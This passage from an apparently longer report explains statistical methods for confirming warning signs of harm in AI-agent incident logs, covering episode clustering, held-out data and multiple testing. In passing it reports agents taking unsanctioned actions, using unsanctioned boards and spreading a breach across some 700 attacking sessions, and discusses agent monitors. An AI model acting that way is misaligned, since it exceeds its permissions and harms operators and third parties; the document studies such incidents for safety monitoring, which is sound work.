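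Even the count of one incident depends on where the episode begins and ends. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same inquiry, mentions that agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The investigation covered neither. An analyst could treat all of this as one episode or several. The breach and the AISI test aren't clearly independent either. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both, though it accounted for only about 5% of the activity in the OpenAI case, and in both cases some agents had tasks that were, or appeared to be, impossible within the rules.

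### The design effect

Statisticians describe the dependence within a group by the intraclass correlation, written $r$. It is the correlation between two members of the same group. For a signal that each harm shows with probability $p$, it is

$$r = \frac{P(\text{both of two harms in an episode show the signal}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

$r$ is 0 if the harms in an episode are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all show the signal or all lack it.

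To see what this does to the evidence, take an episode of $m$ harms and count how many show the signal. With independent harms, the variance of that count is $m\,p(1-p)$. With dependent harms, each of the $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs adds a covariance of $r\,p(1-p)$, so the variance becomes

$$m\,p(1-p)\,[\,1 + (m-1)r\,].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, credits it to Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of harms by the design effect gives the effective number of harms, which is the number of independent harms that would give an equally precise estimate. For 200 harms in 40 episodes of five:

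| Correlation $r$ | If one harm shows the signal, chance that another in its episode does | Design effect | Effective number of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 1.4 | 143 |
| 0.25 | 29% | 2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 3 | 67 |
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 40 |

The correlation $r$ differs between signals. All five customers hit by a faulty update have the same model version, so $r$ is 1 when model version is the signal, but typing in capital letters may be nearly independent across customers. The effective number of harms in a log therefore depends on the signal being tested. The analyst can't estimate $r$ well from the harms themselves, because an unrelated signal marks only two of 40 episodes on average. Ordinary sessions, grouped by customer and software version in the same way, can give a better estimate if their correlation is similar.

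When episodes differ in size, the group size $m$ in the formula becomes an average in which large episodes weigh more, $\sum m_e^2 / \sum m_e$, where $m_e$ is the number of harms in episode $e$. Suppose one faulty update caused 40 of the 200 harms and the other 160 are independent. For a signal with $r = 1$, the average is

$$\frac{40^2 + 160 \times 1^2}{200} = 8.8,$$

and the effective number of harms is $200/8.8$, or about 23. Without the update, the other 160 harms would have been worth 160. Including its 40 copies makes the estimate much worse, because a single event now controls a fifth of the total. If an analyst added the 700 attacking sessions from the Hugging Face breach to 200 independent harms, the effective number would fall below two. Counting the update once gives 161 independent harms, and counting the breach once gives 201.

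### The worked example with 40 episodes

Suppose that the 200 harms in the example came from 40 episodes of five harms each, and that a signal marks either all the harms in an episode or none. An unrelated signal has a 5% chance of marking each episode. A real signal triples the risk that an episode starts, so its chance of marking each one is 13.6%.

If the analyst doesn't know about the episodes and still flags every signal seen in at least 16 harms, a signal now only has to appear in four episodes to be flagged, since four episodes contain 20 harms. The table compares this test with the original example and with a test that counts episodes.

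| | 200 independent harms | 40 episodes, harms counted | 40 episodes, episodes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to pass | 16 harms | 16 harms | 5 episodes |
| Chance that an unrelated signal passes | 4.4% | 13.8% | 4.8% |
| Unrelated signals flagged, of 390 | 17 | 54 | 19 |
| Real signals flagged, of 10 | 9.95 | 8.1 | 6.5 |

Counting episodes brings the error rate back to about 5%, but with 40 episodes the power is only 65%. The 99.5% calculated earlier assumed 200 independent harms.

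Holding out data doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the analyst divides the log into halves of 100 harms each and keeps every episode whole, so that each half has 20 episodes. In the discovery part, a signal must appear in at least 10 of the 100 harms. With independent harms, an unrelated signal does this with probability 0.03. With episodes of five it needs only two of the 20, and the probability is

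$$1 - 0.95^{20} - 20 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{19} \approx 0.26.$$

About 103 of the 390 unrelated signals therefore pass, compared with 11 if the harms were independent.

The test on the held-out part is stricter, for reasons given in the section on screening. In this example, a signal must mark at least 13 of the 100 harms to pass. If the harms are independent, an unrelated signal passes with probability 0.0015, and the analyst would confirm about 0.02 unrelated signals on average. If the harms come in episodes of five, marking three episodes is enough, and the probability rises to 0.075. About 8 of the 103 unrelated signals that reach this test then pass it, even though the analyst has kept the held-out part unseen and the two halves are independent. The p-values in both halves are too low because the test treats 20 episodes as 100 independent harms.

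If the analyst counts episodes in both halves instead, the false confirmations fall back to about 0.02. With a comparable procedure that requires four of the 20 episodes in the discovery part and five of 20 in the held-out part, the analyst can expect to confirm only about 0.4 of the ten real signals, compared with 5.5 if there had been 200 independent harms. A later section discusses whether a log with so few episodes should be split at all.

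Splitting individual sessions at random causes a different problem. A signal that marks five of the 40 episodes by chance appears in 25 harms, and about half of them land in each part. The signal then has about an 80% chance of appearing in at least 10 harms in both parts. This looks like a replication even though the discovery and held-out parts contain the same five episodes. About 19 of the 390 unrelated signals will mark five or more episodes.

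With the thresholds of 10 and 13 harms, random splitting gives about 10 false confirmations, only slightly more than the 8 from keeping episodes whole. The analyst can eliminate the 8 by counting episodes instead of harms, but this would not fix random splitting, because nearly every marked episode would be counted in both halves. An episode of five harms falls entirely into one half only about once in 16 times. The analyst therefore has to define the episodes before splitting the data. The next section discusses other ways to divide the data, such as by time or by operator.

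### Merging duplicates

The analyst starts by removing repeated records of the same event. Allmendinger and colleagues did this for public databases by first joining records that shared an identifier or an article URL. They then grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and a language model divided each group into separate incidents. The automatic grouping couldn't merge events that human editors had listed separately. The model compared those pairs individually. If it judged two events to be the same, two more runs checked the pair without seeing the first answer, and the majority decided.

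Russo and colleagues automated the related task of matching new reports to existing incidents. Their program converts texts into numerical vectors that reflect meaning and ranks the known incidents by similarity to the report, though an editor would still choose from the list. Using descriptions as well as titles improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points.

Both methods assume that records of the same event resemble each other more than records of different events do. This assumption may fail for agents, because two unrelated deletions can produce nearly identical error messages, and two customers hit by the same fault may describe it quite differently. An operator has better information for matching records, including session numbers, accounts, software versions and exact times.

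The criteria for merging records shouldn't include the candidate signals. If an analyst merges two harms because both followed an ignored stop command, the presence of that signal reduces the evidence for it. Grouping by remedy can also undercount evidence. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) defines a failure mode as a recurring pattern that the same concrete mitigation could detect or prevent. It also warns against reporting both a defect and the failure to notice that defect, which would count one failure twice. Grouping by remedy works well for deciding what to fix, but it would merge ten deletions that one permission check could have prevented, even if they had separate origins and were therefore ten pieces of evidence about a warning sign.

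### One count per episode

After removing duplicates, the analyst can count each episode once. The simplest way is to keep only the first harm in each episode and apply the binomial test from the first section to them. This assumes that episodes are independent and that an unrelated signal is as common in first harms as in ordinary sessions. Using the first harm also avoids counting signals that are reactions to the episode, such as a warning that support staff sent to customers after the first deletion.

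Marking an episode whenever any of its harms shows the signal creates false positives. If a signal unrelated to harm appears in 5% of sessions and varies independently within an episode of five harms, the chance that at least one harm shows it is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. A test that compares this with the 5% rate for single sessions would flag nearly every such signal. The analyst can use this rule only if they also group comparison sessions into sets of five and apply it to each set.

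Keeping only the first harm in each episode discards any differences within the episode. For a signal with $r = 0$, the 40 first harms contain a fifth of the information in the 200. An analyst who expects many such signals would lose less information by averaging each signal over the harms in an episode, but the simple binomial test would no longer apply.

### Permuting signals between episodes

A permutation test can work with averages or any other summary. The analyst groups the comparison sessions into episodes too, for example by customer and week, and calculates how much more common the signal is in the harmful episodes. The computer then shuffles the signals between episodes. Each episode's complete set of signals moves as a block to another episode, while the harm labels stay where they are. After 9,999 shuffles, the p-value is

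$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one}}{1 + 9{,}999}.$$

Because the blocks stay whole, the test accounts for dependence within episodes without an estimate of $r$. It also preserves the overlap between signals, which will be useful when testing many of them together.

Grouping the comparison sessions matters because the 5% in the binomial test may be less precise than an estimate from two million independent sessions. If the sessions come from 400 equally large customers, and the signal appears in either all of a customer's sessions or none, the 5% is based on 400 observations and has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The 40 harm episodes are still the larger source of error, with a standard error of 3.4 points.

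The permutation test assumes that if the signal were unrelated to harm, any episode could equally well have had any set of signals. This fails if, for example, most harmful episodes come from March and a signal became common in March for other reasons. Shuffling only between episodes from the same month would fix this. Differences between tasks raise the same concern, as the section on biases discusses. But restricted shuffling leaves fewer possible arrangements. Three harmful episodes and seven others can be arranged in only 120 ways, so no p-value can be below 1/120.

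### Cluster-robust errors

Cluster-robust standard errors keep all 200 harms and correct the uncertainty afterwards. If episode $e$ has $m_e$ harms, of which $x_e$ show the signal, and $\hat p$ is the share among all $n$ harms, the standard error of that share is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_e (x_e - m_e \hat p)^2}.$$

The formula adds up the deviations within each episode before squaring them. Deviations in the same direction produce a large sum, while unrelated ones tend to cancel. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which recommends the method for language model tests with groups of related questions, compares it to a "sliding scale" between counting each group as a single observation and counting all its members as independent. For a signal that marks five of the 40 episodes, the ordinary standard error is 2.3 percentage points and the cluster-robust one is 5.2.

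The method assumes many independent episodes. With few episodes, the standard error tends to be too small. *GYROval* cites Cameron and Miller's minimum of about 50 clusters and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of 8% to 12%.

For rare signals, even 40 episodes are too few for the standard error formula to be reliable. A signal unrelated to harm marks none of the 40 in 13% of logs. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, so a nominal 95% confidence interval misses the true rate of 5% in about 13% of logs. In a one-sided search for warning signs, the formula makes the test too strict, because signals that mark many episodes by chance also get larger standard errors. A signal then needs six marked episodes to pass instead of five, and power falls from 65% to 47%. The exact count of episodes is therefore the better test here.

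With a small sample, the analyst can also model the clusters. *Position* (2025), which argues against using the usual bell-curve approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points, uses a beta-binomial model for grouped questions. Applied to incidents, the model gives each episode its own probability of showing the signal, drawn from a distribution around an overall average. A parameter $d$ controls how closely these probabilities cluster around the average, and the intraclass correlation is $1/(d+1)$. The analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution, which is hard to check when the log has only two or three marked episodes.

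### When the boundaries are uncertain

Each of these remedies needs a list of episodes, and it is often unclear which harms belong together. Allmendinger and colleagues told their language model to keep records apart when in doubt, because a missed merge leaves only a duplicate, while a wrong merge erases an incident. That is sensible for a catalogue, but an analyst testing warning signs should merge when unsure. In such a test, a missed merge counts one event twice and produces false warning signs, whereas a wrong merge mainly reduces statistical power, provided that each episode is represented by its first harm.

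The analyst can also choose a narrow and a broad definition of an episode before running the test. The narrow one might group harms from the same update, and the broad one all harms from the same customer or the same week. If a signal passes under both, the result is fairly unlikely to come from counting related harms as independent. If it passes only under the narrow one, the result depends on the assumption that the narrow episodes have separate origins, which someone should investigate.

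Engineers can also calculate how much hidden overlap would undermine a result. Suppose a signal marks eight of the 40 episodes, which gives a p-value of 0.0007. If four of the eight shared an origin, they would count as one, leaving five marked episodes among 37 and a p-value of 0.036. If five shared an origin, the p-value would be 0.10. Engineers can then check whether five of the eight could plausibly have a common cause, which is much easier than determining the origin of every harm in the log.

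### When dependence crosses every boundary

Sometimes no grouping makes the episodes independent. One customer's harms may involve three software versions, and each version may have harmed dozens of customers. If the analyst merges all harms connected by either a customer or a version, nearly the whole log can end up in one episode. A common alternative is to calculate the cluster-robust variance once by customer and once by version, add the two, and subtract the variance clustered by customer-version combination. This accounts for both kinds of overlap, but it needs many customers and many versions, and an operator may have used only four versions in a year.

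A factor shared by every session, harmful or not, is less of a problem. If all two million sessions ran the same model, sharing that model can't make a signal more common in harmful sessions than in harmless ones, and the episodes can still be independent given the model. However, the conclusion applies only to that model, because the log contains no evidence about whether the signal would precede harm with its successor.

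Independent incidents are hardest to count when agents can reach one another. In the Hugging Face breach, the harm spread from agent to agent, so any division of the 700 attackers into groups would have separated agents that were acting together. No formula can recover independent events from such a log, so the breach should count as one episode. An analyst who needs more episodes has to find breaches that began elsewhere, among agents that had no contact with these.

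## Choosing the held-out part and keeping it unseen

Once the harms are grouped into episodes, the analyst has to decide which episodes to hold out. A random half of last year's log would contain only last year's sessions, but an operator wants warnings about next month's sessions, probably with a newer model. The analyst could instead hold out a later period, another model version or another operator's data, though a signal that passes one of these tests can fail another.

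### Exchangeability

To apply a held-out result to other data, the analyst has to assume exchangeability. Write $Z_i$ for the full record of episode $i$, meaning its signals and whether it involved harm. Episodes are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that for every reordering $\pi$

$$P(Z_1=z_1,\dots,Z_n=z_n)=P(Z_{\pi(1)}=z_1,\dots,Z_{\pi(n)}=z_n).$$

If the analyst chooses the held-out episodes at random, the discovery and held-out parts are exchangeable however the log was collected, because each episode had the same chance of being held out. Random selection cannot make next month's episodes exchangeable with the logged ones.

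Suppose one large customer accounts for 5% of sessions, gives its agents unusually risky work, and is the only one that writes its prompts in German. German prompts then precede harm three times as often as other prompts. A random holdout will probably confirm this pattern, and correctly, because German prompts are a precursor in this log, but the signal will become useless if the customer leaves.

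The table compares the four holdouts. Its third column leaves out bad luck, which is common. With 100 independent harms in the held-out part and a threshold of 13, a signal that triples the risk fails 38% of the time even if nothing has changed.

| Held-out part | What a pass shows | What a failure may mean | Assumption needed for future use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random episodes | The association wasn't a fluke of the discovery part | It was a fluke, or much weaker than it looked | Future episodes are exchangeable with the whole log |
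| Later period | The association outlasted whatever changed between the periods | A new model, monitor or customer mix removed a real association | The next period will differ no more than these two did |
| Another model version | The association isn't peculiar to one model | It is peculiar to one model, or the two models do different work | The next model resembles both in the relevant behavior |
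| Another operator | The association doesn't depend on one company's customers, prompts or logging | The companies record the signal or the harm differently | The company that will use the signal resembles both |

### Why a random split can be too easy

Ecologists have studied this problem for years, because neighboring sites and consecutive seasons resemble each other, as sessions from one customer do. In *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) quote a 1974 description of the cautious statistician who sets aside a random part of the sample and then "plays without inhibition with what's left". They object that a random part is not an independent test when the data are related in such ways.

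One of their examples is a lizard that spread from island to island. Nearby islands have similar lizard populations because of how the animals dispersed, and they also have similar climates. A model will therefore use climate to predict where the lizard lives, even if climate has no effect on it. The model could fail completely in another archipelago, but a random holdout won't reveal this because each held-out island has close neighbors in the part used to build the model.

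The remedy is to hold out whole blocks, such as a region, a period or a group of animals. Across their simulations and case studies, Roberts and colleagues found that block holdouts were nearly always more appropriate than random ones for predicting new data or choosing causal predictors. *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for Species Distribution Modeling* (2025) compared several ways of splitting data on a plant and a migratory fish, and checked the models on later data. Random splits overstated the AUROC, a measure of discrimination, by up to 0.16. Most of this bias disappeared when the blocks were as wide as the distance over which neighboring sites resemble each other.

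Both studies concern models that combine many predictors. Such models are more likely to fit the quirks of one place than a test of one signal is. But the analyst's search through 400 signals has a similar weakness, because any of them may happen to mark a particular customer or month.

Blocks can also make the test unfairly hard. Roberts and colleagues warn that holding out a block may remove a whole range of conditions from the data used to build the model. If only the newest agents can make payments, for example, an analyst who holds out the latest months won't find a signal that involves payments.

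### Splitting by time

A later period is probably the best default for an operator that wants to use the signals on its own agents, because the test then resembles the intended use. The analyst searches the earlier months for signals and tests them on the later ones.

Splitting the data by date can put one episode in both parts. If a faulty update goes out in the last week of June and customers lose data until the middle of July, a split on 1 July divides the episode. An analyst who has recognized the episode can assign all of it to the earlier part. To guard against unrecognized episodes, they can also leave a gap between the two parts and discard the harms that fall in it. Roberts and colleagues describe similar buffers around held-out sites. The gap should be at least as long as a series of related harms usually lasts. If 200 harms are spread evenly over a year, a three-week gap removes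 about 12 of them.

The test should also leave out the end of the log, because harms take time to surface. If customers need up to six weeks to notice missing data, some harmful sessions from the last six weeks still look harmless. They are too few to affect the comparison sessions, but the harms already recorded from those weeks would mostly be ones that people notice quickly, and these may have different warning signs from harms that take longer to notice.

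A real signal can also fail because the operator changed something between the periods. Suppose the operator starts to require human approval in sessions with the signal, and approval prevents two thirds of the harms there. The risk in those sessions falls from 2.7 to 0.9 in 10,000, the same as in all other sessions. The signal now appears in 5% of harms, which matches its share of sessions, and its chance of passing a test with 100 harms falls from 62% to 0.15%. It fails because of the approvals, though the agents are as dangerous as before when nobody checks them.

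A change in logging can be nearly as damaging. Suppose a new monitor records only half of the signal's occurrences in both harmful and harmless sessions. The signal then appears in 2.5% of harmless sessions and 6.8% of harms, so the odds ratio is still about 2.9. But if the analyst keeps the threshold of 13 harms, which assumes a background rate of 5%, the chance of passing is only 2%. Lowering the threshold to nine harms to suit the new rate raises that chance to 24%.

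The analyst can detect the logging change without looking at any held-out harms by comparing how often the signal appears in harmless sessions before and after the boundary. With a million sessions on each side, even a small shift will be obvious. Because a logging change can alter how often the signal appears, the comparison sessions for the held-out test should also come from the held-out period. This comparison wouldn't reveal the approval rule, so the analyst also needs a dated list of changes to models, permissions and safeguards.

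### Another model or another operator

Holding out a model version tests whether a warning sign would still work after an upgrade. But versions usually follow one another, so the held-out data also comes from a different period. The analyst can separate the effects of the model and the period only if the operator ran two versions at the same time, preferably on similar tasks. Often, one of the models also has too few harms for a useful test. In the AI Security Institute's test described earlier, nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5. An analyst who searched those nine for warning signs and held out all other models would have only one run with unsanctioned actions left for testing.

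Another operator's log would provide the broadest test if both operators define the harm and the signals the same way. Analysts without such a log may use a second public database, but it is a poor substitute because both databases may draw on the same news stories.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,331 reported incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC (another public repository) and 47 from the AI Incident Database. All three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports. The methodology section lists duplicates among the exclusions but doesn't explain how the researchers recognized them. Matching by date would have been difficult, because the OECD records give a full date and the other two usually give only a year. The researchers acknowledge that the repositories may record related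 events separately, and they ask readers to treat the totals as counts of reports, not of distinct failures.

That is adequate for its purpose of describing what kinds of harm reach the public, but it would be inadequate for a replication. Suppose 5% of incidents ordinarily have some feature, and by luck 10 of the 100 incidents in one database have it. If a second database of 100 incidents shared none with the first, the chance of finding 10 or more with the feature would be about 3%. If the two databases shared 60 incidents, the chance would be 22%.

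The analyst can merge the databases and remove duplicates before dividing what remains. This prevents the same event from appearing in both parts, but it doesn't remove the reporting bias described earlier, because every incident in either database first had to interest a journalist, a court or a regulator.

### How current studies split their data

Several 2026 papers try to predict from the early steps of an agent's run whether it will fail, using methods close to what an incident analyst would need. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a warning system on runs from four benchmarks. They used 70% of each benchmark's runs to train the system, 10% to set the alert threshold, 10% to choose between versions and 10% for the final test. They also fixed the program that extracts features from a run before training, using only the training runs. With a threshold meant to give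 false alarms on 10% of successful runs, the system caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

Benchmarks typically give the same task to many agents. If runs of one task fall on both sides of a split, a monitor can do well by learning which tasks are hard. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, prevented this by keeping all runs of a task on the same side. They collected 2,183 runs by five models and used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the tasks in turn after training the monitor on the other four. One of their benchmarks has 300 tasks on 136 websites, so many sites still appear on both sides. They therefore also tested the monitor on categories of website left out of its training, and report that it still worked.

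Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, gave agents misleading search results and predicted failure from the first tool call alone. In a held-out test that kept groups of related runs together, the AUROC was 0.80 for one model and 0.85 for another. The AUROC fell to about 0.75 for both when they removed the runs with the most blatantly wrong results.

These papers split their data by run, task, website category or group within a benchmark, which makes sense for comparing prediction methods. An operator would also want to know whether a monitor trained in spring still works in autumn. The outcomes these papers predict, such as a wrong answer or an unfinished task, are common and harmless.

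None of the AI studies discussed so far has confirmed a precursor of real harm on held-out incident data. Jiao and colleagues count which failures occur alongside which harms, but they fit no models and test no hypotheses. An operator may have run a held-out test privately.

### How information leaks out of a held-out part

Leakage occurs when information from the test data influences the choices that the test is supposed to check. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered earlier reviews and found leakage in 294 papers across 17 scientific fields. Without the total number of papers examined, this count doesn't show how common the error is, but it does show that many competent researchers make it. In their case study on predicting civil wars, leakage made results look too good. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for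 ML-based science*, from their newsletter AI Snake Oil, mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone noticed the leakage.

DataEval's *Data Leakage* describes a taxonomy of eight types of leakage in three groups. *Bad Machine Learning Makes Bad Science*, a report on a workshop at Princeton, lists two that matter especially for incident logs: duplicates that appear in both the training and test data, and features chosen because they did well on the test data.

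The second mistake is easy to make by accident. Suppose the analyst ranks all 400 signals on the whole log, keeps those seen in at least 16 of the 200 harms, and then tests them on a random half of the same log, where a signal passes if it appears in at least 10 of the 100 harms. About 17 unrelated signals get onto the list. Each would have about a 3% chance of passing on a half that the analyst had never used, but it has about a 31% chance here because this half contains harms that helped to select it. About five false signals would pass instead of at most one.

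Leakage through labels is harder to see. After several incidents with live credentials, investigators may start looking for live credentials and count a borderline case as a harm because it fits the pattern. If they label the whole log this way, the pattern will appear in both the held-out part and the rest. The definition of harm has to be final before anyone searches for signals, and the people who apply it shouldn't know which signals look promising.

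Many signals also need a cutoff, such as "more than six failed commands". If the analyst tries several cutoffs on the whole log and keeps the one that best separates harms from other sessions, the held-out harms have influenced the choice. Setting the cutoff at the value that 5% of harmless sessions exceed is much safer, because it doesn't require looking at the harms.

Using a language model to label transcripts can leak hidden information in two ways. The analyst may refine the model's instructions by checking them against cases from the whole log, or include held-out incidents in the instructions as examples. The model's training data may also include accounts of a famous incident, so the model may recognize the transcript and infer the outcome even if the end is cut off. Pan and colleagues used a model that reads the whole of a failed run to mark where it went wrong, which is reasonable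 for labelling the outcome but not for labelling a signal.

The engineers who list the 400 candidate signals probably investigated some of the harms themselves. If they suggest a signal because of an incident that later lands in the held-out part, the test partly repeats their own observation. Random splitting can't prevent this, but holding out a later period can, if the engineers write the list before that period begins.

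### Giving the data to a custodian

A promise not to look is hard to keep and impossible for others to verify. Fafchamps and Labonne (2017), in *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference on Causal Effects*, propose that someone else hold the data. Their procedure is for academic papers, but it needs little adaptation:

1. The researchers assemble and clean the data. At this stage they don't see which cases received the treatment under study.
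2. A third party divides the data at random, sends the researchers one part and keeps the other. It also scrambles the identifiers, so that nobody can work out which cases are missing.
3. The researchers explore their part freely and present the results to colleagues.
4. Referees criticize the analysis, and the researchers revise it until everyone accepts a final list of tests.
5. The third party releases the other part. The researchers run the agreed tests on it without changes and publish those results.

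In a company, the custodian could be a data team that doesn't report to the analyst. The team would split the data by whole episodes, as Fafchamps and Labonne do by clusters, and withhold the harm labels while the analyst defines the signals. Managers, like referees, might ask for another analysis, but their requests would do no damage as long as they come before step 5.

Fafchamps and Labonne compared sample splitting with a pre-analysis plan, a list of tests that researchers write before they see any data and then run on the full sample. In their simulations, one of 100 hypotheses was true. The split procedure tested all 100 on one half of the sample and retested the significant ones on the other half, while the plan could include only ten. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the split procedure had over 80% power from about 3,000 observations, and for an effect of 0.1 it needed 10,000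 or more. The plan was better if it was certain to include the true hypothesis. If it had only a 50% chance of including it, the split procedure was better from about 1,500 observations.

These sample sizes don't apply directly to session counts, because half of all observations in the simulations received the treatment, whereas harm occurs in one session in 10,000. A log with 200 harms and unlimited comparison sessions gives an estimate of a difference about as precise as 800 observations would in their design. They advise against the method for small samples.

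Holding out public data isn't fully credible, because nobody can prove that they haven't already looked at it. That rules out most incident databases, except for entries that editors haven't yet published.

### Testing more than once

If a favorite signal fails the agreed tests, adjusting its definition and trying again raises the chance of a false positive. Ten independent attempts at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one.

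In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show that using held-out data to choose features can greatly inflate the accuracy later measured on that data. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 random features and a label decided by a coin toss. A simulated analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both parts, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and measured its accuracy on the same held-out part. The classifier scored over 63%, although no classifier can be expected to predict a coin toss correctly more than half the time.

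Their solution is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out part. The analyst may ask for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, for example the share of records with some feature. For each request:

1. The algorithm computes the average in the training part and in the held-out part.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold $T$, to which it adds a little random noise.
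3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two parts roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, the training result was probably a fluke. The algorithm then returns the held-out average plus random noise.

The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group while revealing almost nothing about any one member. An analyst who can learn almost nothing about individual held-out records can't fit a hypothesis to their quirks. The number of requests can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out part, as long as the number that reach step 4 grows no faster than the square of that size.

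The algorithm works poorly when there are few harms. In the example, only 27 of the two million sessions contain both a harm and a typical real signal. As a share of all sessions, that is far below any usable threshold, so the algorithm would return the training figure every time. The analyst has to restrict the requests to harms, which leaves 100 records in each part instead of 10,000. Chance alone will then typically make an unrelated signal's shares in the two parts differ by 3 percentage points, while a real signal differs from an unrelated one by only 8.6 points. The threshold has to fit between those figures. One harm changes a share by a full point, so the noise needed to hide it would be at least about that large. The guarantee also assumes independent records. If the 100 harms come in 20 episodes, one episode changes the share by 5 points, which leaves hardly any room for the threshold.

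*The Generic Holdout*, by Nakkiran and Błasiok, describes a simpler method that suits small samples better. The custodian tells the analyst only whether a signal passed, without a p-value or a count. Until a signal passes, every answer is "no", so the analyst could have listed the same signals in advance by assuming that each would fail. The usual correction for a list of that length is therefore enough if the analyst stops at the first success. An analyst who continues needs a somewhat stricter correction.

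The custodian has to set a maximum number of tests beforehand. The table shows the effect of this limit for 100 independent held-out harms when the chance of any false confirmation must stay below 5%.

| Tests allowed | Harms that must show the signal | Power for a signal that triples the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 62% |
| 100 | 14 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 16 | 28% |

Running fifty times as many tests reduces statistical power by a little over half. That tradeoff is worthwhile for an analyst with many ideas that take effort to develop, but not for one who already has a short list.

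### Waiting for new data

The most secure held-out part consists of incidents that haven't happened yet, because nobody can remember them, label them or tune on them. The analyst fixes the signals, the tests and an end date in advance, then waits. The end date matters because an analyst who tests every month and stops at the first significant result is again testing many times.

If 200 harms took a year to accumulate, another 100 will take about six months, and the operator may well have replaced the model by then. The test would then involve both a later period and a different model version, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

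It also raises an ethical problem. An operator who acts on the signal at once may prevent the harms that would have confirmed it, as in the approval example above, but waiting lets people get hurt. Over six months, about 14 harms would occur in sessions with one real signal, and approval could prevent nine of them. As a compromise, the operator could require approval in a random half of the sessions with the signal. The other half would still show whether the signal precedes harm, and comparing the halves would show whether approval helps.

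## Screening many signals and confirming the few that pass

Once a custodian has locked away half of the log, the analyst has 100 harms to search and another 100 to test on later. The analyst can search the first 100 in any way, but the test has to follow rules fixed in advance.

### The two-stage procedure

1. Screen every candidate signal on the discovery part. This step needs no correction for multiple tests, because nothing found here counts as a result yet.
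2. Choose how many signals to carry forward.
3. Write down each signal's definition, the direction of the expected association, and the exact test.
4. Open the held-out part once and run the tests as written.
5. Correct for the number of signals carried forward, and ignore those dropped in step 2.

In the worked example, still assuming the harms are independent, the analyst carries forward every signal that appears in at least 10 of the 100 discovery harms. A real signal does this 89% of the time and an unrelated one 2.8% of the time, so about 20 signals pass. To keep the chance of any false confirmation at or below 5%, the analyst tests each of the 20 at a level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. At that level, a signal is confirmed if it appears in at least 13 of the 100 held-out harms.

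| | Real signals | Unrelated signals |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 10 | 390 |
| Pass the screen (10 or more of 100) | 8.9 | 11 |
| Pass the held-out test (13 or more of 100) | 5.5 | 0.02 |

If the analyst corrected the held-out test for all 400 candidates, the threshold would be 16 harms, and only about 2.5 of the 8.9 real signals would pass.

Writing down the predicted direction before the test also helps. An analyst who would accept a signal that is either more or less common among harms has to split the 0.0025 significance level between the two possibilities, which raises the upper threshold to 14 harms and lowers the power from 62% to 50%.

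### Why the smaller correction is valid

Let $D$ be everything the analyst saw in the discovery part, $S$ the set of $k$ signals carried forward, and $\alpha = 0.05$. If a signal $j$ in $S$ is unrelated to harm, its held-out p-value $p_j$ is at most $\alpha/k$ with probability at most $\alpha/k$. The held-out part is independent of $D$, so this stays true whatever the analyst saw in $D$. The chance that at least one unrelated signal passes is no larger than the sum of their separate chances:

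$$P(\text{any unrelated signal in } S \text{ passes} \mid D) \;\le \sum_{\substack{j \in S \\ j \text{ unrelated}}} P(p_j \le \alpha/k \mid D) \;\le\; k \cdot \frac{\alpha}{k} = \alpha.$$

This holds for every possible $D$, so it holds overall. *Planning for gold* (Bekerman, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this proof for observational studies with many outcomes. The 380 dropped signals don't appear in the sum because nobody tests them on the held-out part.

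The proof requires the two parts to be independent, but the signals can overlap in any way. If an episode has harms in both parts, the parts are no longer independent, and the second inequality can fail.

The levels also don't have to be equal, as long as they add up to $\alpha$. An analyst with one favorite signal among the 20 could test it at 0.025 and divide the other 0.025 among the remaining 19. The favorite would then need 11 harms to pass instead of 13, which raises its power to 82%, while the others would need 14 and have 50% power. The analyst has to choose the favorite before opening the held-out part.

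### How many signals to carry forward

A lenient screen keeps more real signals but makes the held-out test stricter. The table shows this tradeoff, using the number of signals that would typically pass the screen.

| Discovery harms needed | Carried forward (real + unrelated) | Held-out harms needed | Real signals confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 10 + 390 | 16 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 9.7 + 50 | 14 | 4.9 |
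| 10 | 8.9 + 11 | 13 | 5.5 |
| 12 | 7.3 + 1.7 | 12 | 5.3 |
| 14 | 5.0 + 0.2 | 12 | 3.6 |

Because harms are counted in whole numbers, the held-out threshold is 13 for any number of signals from 12 to 34. An analyst with 20 signals can add another 14 without raising the threshold.

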